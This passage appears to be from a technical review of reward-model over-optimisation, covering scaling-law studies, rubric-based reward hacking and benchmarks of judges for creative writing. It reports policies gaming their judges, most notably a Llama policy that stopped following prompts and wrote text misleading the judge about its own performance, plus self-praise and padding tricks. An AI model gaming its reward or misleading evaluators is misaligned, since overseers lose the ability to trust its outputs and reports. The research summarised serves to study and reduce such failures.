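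The model must also produce draft C before training can reinforce it. A group of eight drafts for one prompt will include a one-in-a-thousand draft only 0.8% of the time. But if C uses a trick that works on any prompt, such as the paragraph of self-praise, a step with 128 prompts and eight drafts each will include at least one example 64% of the time, and a run has hundreds of steps. Training is therefore most likely to find failures that work on any prompt.

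Whether the optimum is worth reaching depends on the errors real judges make, and theory can only make assumptions about those. Settling the question by sampling would take a very large sample. If one in a million of the starting model's drafts is of a certain kind, that kind probably won't appear among 16,000 test texts. Yet at β = 0.1, such drafts make up most of the optimum if the judge scores them about 1.4 points above everything else.

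## Controlled experiments with a stand-in for true quality

To measure a judge's errors during training, researchers need an independent way to tell how good each draft is. Human readers could provide one, but this would be expensive. The policy changes throughout a run, so they would have to read new drafts at every stage, and the differences between stages can be so small that each comparison needs many readers.

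In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human readers and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of texts, then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. They also scored the policy's texts with the gold model, but did not use those scores to train the policy.

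With this design, researchers can detect over-optimisation by checking when the gold score starts to fall while the training judge's score keeps rising. But they can't detect a bad text that both judges score highly, because the design treats the gold judge's score as true quality.

The gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. The reward models trained on its labels ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a broad mix of written instructions as prompts.

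### Two curves for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues optimised against the reward models using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ drafts from the starting model, without changing its weights, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

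With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R(d)$ the gain in gold score over that model. These curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains wear off. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of a run, because it implies an infinite slope there.

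Differentiating the second curve shows where it peaks:

$$R_{\text{RL}}'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting $d^*$ into the formula gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times $d^*$ and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

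The peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small change in $\beta$ can move it a long way. The values below use an invented $\alpha$ of 0.6 and give the gain in standard deviations of the gold score.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.5 | 403 |
| 0.15 | 403 | 3.0 | 2,981 |

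Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, doubles the best achievable gain. A developer who misjudges $\beta$ by that much will misjudge the KL divergence at the peak by a factor of seven.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, while in PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore reaches both its gains and its losses at a much higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of progress within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. When the gold score is plotted against the reward model's score instead, the curves for the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

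Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise. Choosing texts with high scores then partly means choosing lucky ones, and each extra point of score brings only

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. This slows progress but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to texts unlike those the reward model learned from. They give the example of a reward model whose training data contained only cases where the longer answer was better. It would go on rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

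### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the parameter count grew.

More comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Needing more data is a difficulty for literary writing, where the most useful comparisons come from experienced readers and are the most expensive to collect.

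The experiments compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the two judges' scores was also nearly the same for the two policies.

Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the reward model at a given KL divergence but did not improve its gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. This fits the comparison of KL penalties and early stopping in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence even without a penalty.

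The penalty can still help a developer who can't see the gold score and doesn't know when to stop training. If it holds the policy short of the peak in gold score, it prevents the decline. In these experiments, though, it didn't lead the policy to better texts than training without the penalty did at the same distance from the starting model.

A developer can also replace the reward model partway through, after collecting new comparisons on the policy's current texts. Suppose a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a fresh reward model for each, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Each stage then contributes $R_{\text{RL}}(d/k)$, and the total is

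$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula and did not test it. The result cannot hold for large $k$, because the formula does not hold at very short distances.

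### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

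Here $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. The constant cancels when we compare two texts for the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. Since there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty weights. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, comparing each summary with the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the policies peaked after only a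 quarter of the data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates surprisingly well. A parabola in $d$, the form used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Here policy size did matter. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little over-optimisation under IPO. This is compatible with the earlier result, because in these methods one network is both the policy and, in effect, the reward model. Smaller models also relied more on summary length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation.

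### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges are better for training other models when they write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a score. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 texts from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave only a number, while others were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then, by reinforcement learning, to predict its scores.

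Three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts covering a wide range of instructions. The gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The policies trained with judges that gave only a number all ended up severely hacking the reward. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, much as Gao and colleagues had found. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising until the end of training.

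The researchers had also given the judges the standard test, which measures how closely a judge's scores agree with the gold judge's on a fixed set of texts. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, number only | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, number only, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
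| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement did not predict whether using it in training would lead to a collapse. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to one, and the judge with the lowest did not. A fixed test set can't show how a judge will handle the new kinds of text that appear during training.

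Training judges on longer reasoning helped. The gold judge can reason at different lengths, and the researchers trained separate 8-billion-parameter judges on its short, medium and long reasoning. The judge trained on short reasoning used about 43 tokens per text and led to the worst hacking, while the one trained on long reasoning used about 980 and gave the best results.

The KL penalty again failed to prevent reward hacking when the researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge. The hacking was similar at penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which weakens the penalty when the scores are close together, as they are once nearly every draft scores 9.

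Despite the reasoning judges' apparent success, the researchers found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what the prompts asked. In all of the 100 or more outputs they inspected, it instead wrote text that misled the judge about how well it had done the task. Its gold score had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably when the policy found this trick. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning against manipulative text, and rewording them further to target this trick didn't help.

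The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, includes 250 creative-writing prompts on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6% of these comparisons, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also relied on misleading text and won 90.8%, or 99.2% without the benchmark's correction for style. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower.

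The gold-judge design cannot detect this problem, because both scores would have improved. Gao and colleagues predicted something like it in 2022, when they wrote that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge and that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may even have made the problem worse. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably learns some of its mistakes too, and training will then favour texts that exploit mistakes both judges make. That would explain why only these judges led to high gold scores. Liu and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that the written reasoning provides finer-grained supervision, and both explanations could be true.

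### Errors in judging and gaps in the rubric

A rubric splits a judgement into smaller ones, which makes it possible to tell whether a mistake came from the judge or the rubric. Suppose a rubric for the piano story asks for a hidden object that changes how the tuner sees his father. If the judge credits a story that has the object but no father, the judge has erred. If the story meets the criterion but includes three pages of padding that no criterion forbids, the judge was right to credit it, but the rubric was incomplete.

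Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) instead of a single gold judge.

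To find judging errors, they had the panel grade the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion as the rubric did. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the policy's apparent improvement wasn't real. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. These figures are probably too low, because a single panel member's approval was enough to clear a criterion.

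Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the judge credited a criterion when only part of it was met. In 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

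To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers then had the panel of three models compare answers from the starting model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy had gained 1.1 points for completeness and lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

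The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing what belongs in an answer is much easier than listing every way to spoil it. During training, the policy met more of the content criteria, while its answers grew longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once.

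Fiction is probably more exposed to this problem than medicine. A rubric can ask for a twist, a sensory detail and a distinct voice for each character, and a story can have all of these and still be lifeless. The rubric could also penalize lifelessness, but a judge would have to assess that by taste, which the rubric was supposed to avoid.

### Changing the rubric or adding judges

A fixed rubric rewards the same features at every step, so a shortcut that works once keeps working. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. All drafts for a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240. The gold score then declined while the training judge's score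 rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.

Dropping half the criteria raised the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The peaks hardly changed, and on scientific questions the score still fell by 16 points after its peak. The method mainly slows the decline, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little from it. But the gold judge cost about twenty times as much as the training judge, so few developers can afford to run it continuously to find the peak.

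A reward-model ensemble scores each draft with several reward models and gives the policy their average or lowest score. Yang and colleagues note that this requires training and running extra models. Experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues have given mixed results.

An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In the example with three drafts, the judge gave the self-praising draft C a score of 4 when its true value was 0. If that judge were one of four and the other three scored C correctly, C's average would be 1, below the good draft's 2. If all four gave C a 4, averaging would change nothing. Language models seem to share many weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found a nearly identical mix of errors in a weak and a strong judge, and the same misleading text worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

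### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Every judge has flaws, and a policy never exploits all of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study when a policy starts exploiting a flaw by planting a known one in an environment they built, called CHERRL. An ordinary judge scores the text, and a second judge adds half a point if it detects a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The ordinary judge's score alone serves as the measure of quality.

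The experiments tested four features on each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On general instructions, the policy exploited the bonus for particular words from step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only from step 478. Early in training, self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the rest of the reward discouraged it.

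They also tested the trained policies on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 before training. After training on general instructions, it scored 4.4 without a planted flaw and between 3.9 and 4.0 with one. After training on medical questions, it scored 4.1 without a flaw and between 3.3 and 4.0 with one. So the flaws also lowered scores on writing tasks that were not used in training, although a different language model did the scoring.

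Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already have and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They reason that training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. For each kind, they therefore multiply the share of the policy's answers that are of that kind by the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. They then multiply by the number of answers per training step to get exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step.

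Suppose a step contains 256 answers. One type of flawed answer makes up 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time, so its exposure is 3.1 (256 × 0.04 × 0.30). Another type makes up only 0.3% but fools the judge 90% of the time, so its exposure is 0.7. The policy should exploit the first type sooner, even though the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

The test used mathematics problems, a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 known kinds of flawed answer. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have correctly predicted that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and how often the policy produced each flaw would alone have predicted it in 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

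Before fine-tuning, however, only 19 of the policy's roughly 175,000 answers were of a flawed kind, too few for training to amplify within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on data in which about a quarter of the examples were flawed, and they varied the share of each kind to change how often it appeared. In six further runs, they used only two kinds, which made up 3% to 4% of the data, and recorded their predictions in advance. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

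Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few answers succeed and GRPO therefore gives each success a large advantage. On easy problems, a wrongly accepted answer's advantage was about two-fifths as large. Exposure also does not predict what happens after a policy starts exploiting its first flaw. The policy sometimes switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often.

These judges compared each answer with the correct one and gave a yes or no. For a literary judge's graded scores, the closest equivalent to exposure would be how often a feature appears multiplied by how far it raises a draft's score above what the draft deserves. Suppose 40% of the starting model's stories end on a neat moral, which earns them an undeserved 0.2 points, for a product of 0.08. If one story in a thousand includes praise for itself and gains 3 points as a result, the product is 0.003. Training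 should then amplify the neat moral first, though none of these experiments tested this on stories. On this reasoning, a developer who looks only for a judge's largest errors will miss the ones that shape the early part of a run.

### From these tasks to stories

Researchers trained most of these policies on general instructions, summaries, medical and scientific questions or mathematics, and used creative writing mainly in benchmarks afterwards. The gold score is still likely to rise and then fall when policies are trained on creative writing, since it has done so with PPO, GRPO and DPO, with scalar reward models, prompted judges and rubrics, and on several kinds of task. But the step at which it peaked, such as 200 or 240, depends on the judge, prompts and learning rate used, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a run on short stories.

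The gold judge is harder to justify for fiction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts on medical and scientific criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. Someone can also look up the facts in a medical answer. Readers of a story may disagree about its quality, and a single gold score doesn't reflect that disagreement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between their gold judge's labels and what people really want. For literary writing, that gap could easily be larger than the one between the two judges.

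Suppose the training judge and the gold judge both overrate ornate prose. As the policy's stories become more ornate, both scores rise and the result looks like an improvement. If the gold score falls instead, the gold judge has at least detected something the training judge missed, so a falling gold score is better evidence of over-optimisation than a rising one is of good writing. Even a fall isn't conclusive, because the gold judge's errors may change with the policy's style, and only human readers can settle whether that has happened.

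## Tests of reward models against human judgements of writing

Several research groups have tested reward models on pairs of texts that people had already compared. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the text that people preferred, and random guessing gives 50%. Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on such a test, assuming that a more accurate one will train a language model to write better.

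### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been online, so the researchers paired two stories only if the more popular one was posted later. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a gap of at least 25% between the two stories' upvotes. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

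This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on about a million pairs that were not corrected for length levelled off at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred longer stories. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, levelled off at 65%.

| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (8B), trained on LitBench | 78% |
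| Model that answers "A" or "B" directly, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Model that reasons first, trained on LitBench | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Fein and colleagues call both of their pairwise models generative, though only one writes a critique before judging. They conclude that written reasoning adds noise to judgements of stories. But the model that writes critiques learned its reasoning by imitating GPT-4.1, which itself scores only 70%, so the result may be due more to GPT-4.1's weakness as a judge than to reasoning itself.

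They also found that witty or darkly humorous dialogue, self-referential storytelling and a protagonist's inner thoughts predicted a win, while long explanations of an invented world predicted a loss. In the 50 pairs that the researchers read themselves, the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. A policy trained on this judge would presumably learn to favour the same features, and researchers have since used the judge to train story-writing models.

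The test stories were all written by people, but a judge used in training has to score a model's drafts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with the scalar reward model, and showed crowd workers the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers chose the top story 56.4% of the time. The preprint of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports the split as 57% to 41%, describes it as a disagreement rate of about 40%, and adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

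That is a small preference for the widest gap in the judge's scores among 64 stories. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56.4% corresponds to a difference of only 0.26 points. Stories by two closely related models are probably more alike than stories by unrelated Reddit users, and so harder to tell apart. Training poses the same difficulty, because all the drafts in a group come from one policy.

### Pairs matched for length and correctness

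A judge can do well on many preference tests by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to prevent this. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and good enough to publish.

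The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The length matching is fairly loose, since the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
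| Four scalar reward models | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen prompted language models | 46–69% | 42–63% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% and the prompted models 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast these averages with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is one model's result in one language. The three generative models average about 65% when calculated in the same way as the scalar models. All three reason before they choose, and the weakest is barely better than the scalar models, so reasoning alone can't explain the best result.

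The published results also seem to contain an error. Two scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English accuracy in seven of eight genres, which is very unlikely for unrelated models. Excluding both models' English results raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

Some prompted judges did worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 42% of the Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below chance, so it tended to favour the texts they disliked. GPT models have also given high ratings to nonsense prose.

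Accuracy varied widely between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on Chinese role-playing, and Ying and colleagues take such differences as a sign that judges learn fragile rules for each genre. Many of the differences could be due to chance. Nearly every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, which implies that the genre had only about 11 pairs. Random guessing would get at most two or at least nine of 11 pairs right about one time in 15.

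The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss because 13 of the 14 prompted models scored below 50%, although the genre seems to have only 23 pairs. Models from different companies may rate scripts in similar ways that differ from trained annotators' judgements.

### Why the two benchmarks rank judges differently

A scalar reward model was as accurate as any judge tested on LitBench, where reasoning lowered accuracy, but on WritingPreferenceBench scalar models were close to chance and a model that reasons was the most accurate. The clearest difference between the two studies is in the training data. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained their scalar model on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test, while for WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues tested ready-made reward models, one of them built for mathematics.

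The ranking changes again on LitBench when the reward models are not trained specifically for it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested several such models. UltraRM-13B, a scalar model, scored 69.8%, while RM-R1-14B, from the same family as the winner on WritingPreferenceBench, scored 65.1%. This reversal suggests that neither architecture is better at judging writing in general.

The benchmarks also differ in the cues a judge can use. Reddit stories vary in humour, polish and how well they suit the forum, and a judge trained on such pairs can learn to use all of these differences. Ying and colleagues removed the most obvious faults from their benchmark, so a judge that relies on such faults has little basis for choosing between texts.

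The labels also come from different people. Reddit upvotes come from passing readers who enjoyed a story, and Fein and colleagues note in the preprint that the site's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The English half of WritingPreferenceBench reflects the taste of four annotators, who had eight hours of training and scored each text against written standards for its genre. This way of scoring may suit a judge that sets out its reasons before choosing.

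### Edits and verdicts by professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets of writing preferences into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains about 4,700 judgements. Most of the language models they tested on it barely beat guessing. They then trained reward models on paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had revised, treating each revision as better than the original. Both versions have the same content, so the reward model has to learn from the writer's changes, such as cutting a cliché.

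The best of these models reached 74% on the benchmark. The researchers also used it to pick the best of several machine-written revisions, and nine experienced writers compared its choices with alternatives. They agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point. This is more encouraging than the LitBench reader study, partly because agreement rose with the score gap, as expected if larger gaps reflect larger differences in quality. But choosing among a few revisions tests a reward model much less severely than training against it for hundreds of steps.

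Fein and colleagues tried their LitBench model on the same benchmark.

| Part of the Writing Quality Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy of the LitBench model |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

The judge was right on 52% of all the pairs. Fein and colleagues point out that these texts are largely edited versions of drafts written by language models, whereas their own dataset contains whole stories written by people. They also argue that local edits are better suited to revising style than to judging a complete story. Both points are fair, but a policy's drafts are also written by a language model, so the judge's 78% on Reddit stories is little evidence of how it would score those drafts.

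### Training a judge on people's reasons

A preference label records which of two texts won but not why. When developers use these labels to train a generative judge with reinforcement learning, the training can reward false criticism. A judge that criticises a story for a nonexistent plot hole will still pick the winning text about half the time, because there are only two choices.

EnGRICH, the training method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, uses human critiques to score the reasoning as well. One helper model learns from these critiques to list between one and five points that a good comparison of two texts should cover. Another checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

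$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 1 plus a weighted share of $q$ if it picks the right text, and 0 if it picks the wrong one, however persuasive the critique is. The judge uses the helpers only during training.

| Gemma3-12B as judge | LitBench | LM Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark |
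|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Trained on preferences with DPO | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Trained on correct verdicts with GRPO | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Trained with EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

On LitBench, the critiques barely improved results over DPO. The gain on LM Arena was larger, and a smaller judge based on Qwen3-4B also improved there, from 55.5% to 61.2%. None of these judges came near the 78% that Fein and colleagues' model reached after training on all of LitBench, but they were trained on only 6,000 LitBench pairs.

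The method uses 12,000 human critiques, almost none of them about literature. They all come from HelpSteer3, a dataset of general, coding, scientific and multilingual questions. The writing pairs had only preference labels, so the helper model had to infer what matters in a story from critiques of other kinds of answer. Critiques by editors or novelists might teach it more, but would cost far more to collect.

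### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents WEval, a benchmark built from writing prompts that each had five requirements on content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answered each full prompt and then four versions with one to four requirements removed at random. The correct ranking puts the answer to the full prompt first and the answer to the most heavily cut prompt last. WEval measures how closely a judge's ranking matches this one, with 100 for a perfect match.

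They trained Qwen2.5-7B against three of the judges they had tested and measured the results on WritingBench.

| Judge used as the reward | Score on WEval | Trained policy on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 85.4 | 62.1 |
| Their own 7B reward model | 94.6 | 64.4 |

The policy scored 57.0 before training. Training with any of the three judges raised its score, and the better judges raised it more. But with only three judges, their ranking would match the ranking of the policies trained with them one time in six by chance. The winning reward model was also trained on pairs made by removing requirements, the same method used to make the benchmark.

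WEval mainly tests whether an answer does what the prompt asked, which is useful for a report or a letter. It has no pairs in which both stories meet the prompt's requirements but only one is worth reading. An example would be two first-person stories about a piano that are both 800 words long and end at a funeral, as requested.

Li and colleagues provide some further support. They trained policies for 100 steps using four versions of the Gemma judge and tested the policies on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts.

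| How they trained the judge | Judge's accuracy on LitBench | Policy's creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| RC-GRPO, an earlier method that uses critiques | 65.8% | 18.9 |
| GRPO on correct verdicts | 66.7% | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF, another such method | 67.2% | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 21.4 |

The order is the same in both columns. The other six benchmarks used to test these judges give different orders, so one match out of seven could easily be a coincidence.

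Other results, however, are less favourable. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judge that agreed best with the gold judge led to a collapse, while one with lower agreement did not. In the Writing-Zero project, training with the less accurate judge produced the better writer. Both these and the favourable findings could hold if accuracy is most useful for comparing similar judges over short runs. The four Gemma judges share a base model and an output format, and 100 steps give a policy little time to learn to exploit their flaws. In a long run, a judge's rare errors can matter more than its average accuracy, because training reinforces the outputs that the judge wrongly rewards.

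### The same ranking with different spreads

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's drafts nearly equal scores. A less accurate model whose scores are further apart can produce a better policy in the same time.

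The reason follows from the policy gradient. Subtracting the average score $\bar r$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so for any single weight $\theta_k$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta_k}\right].$$

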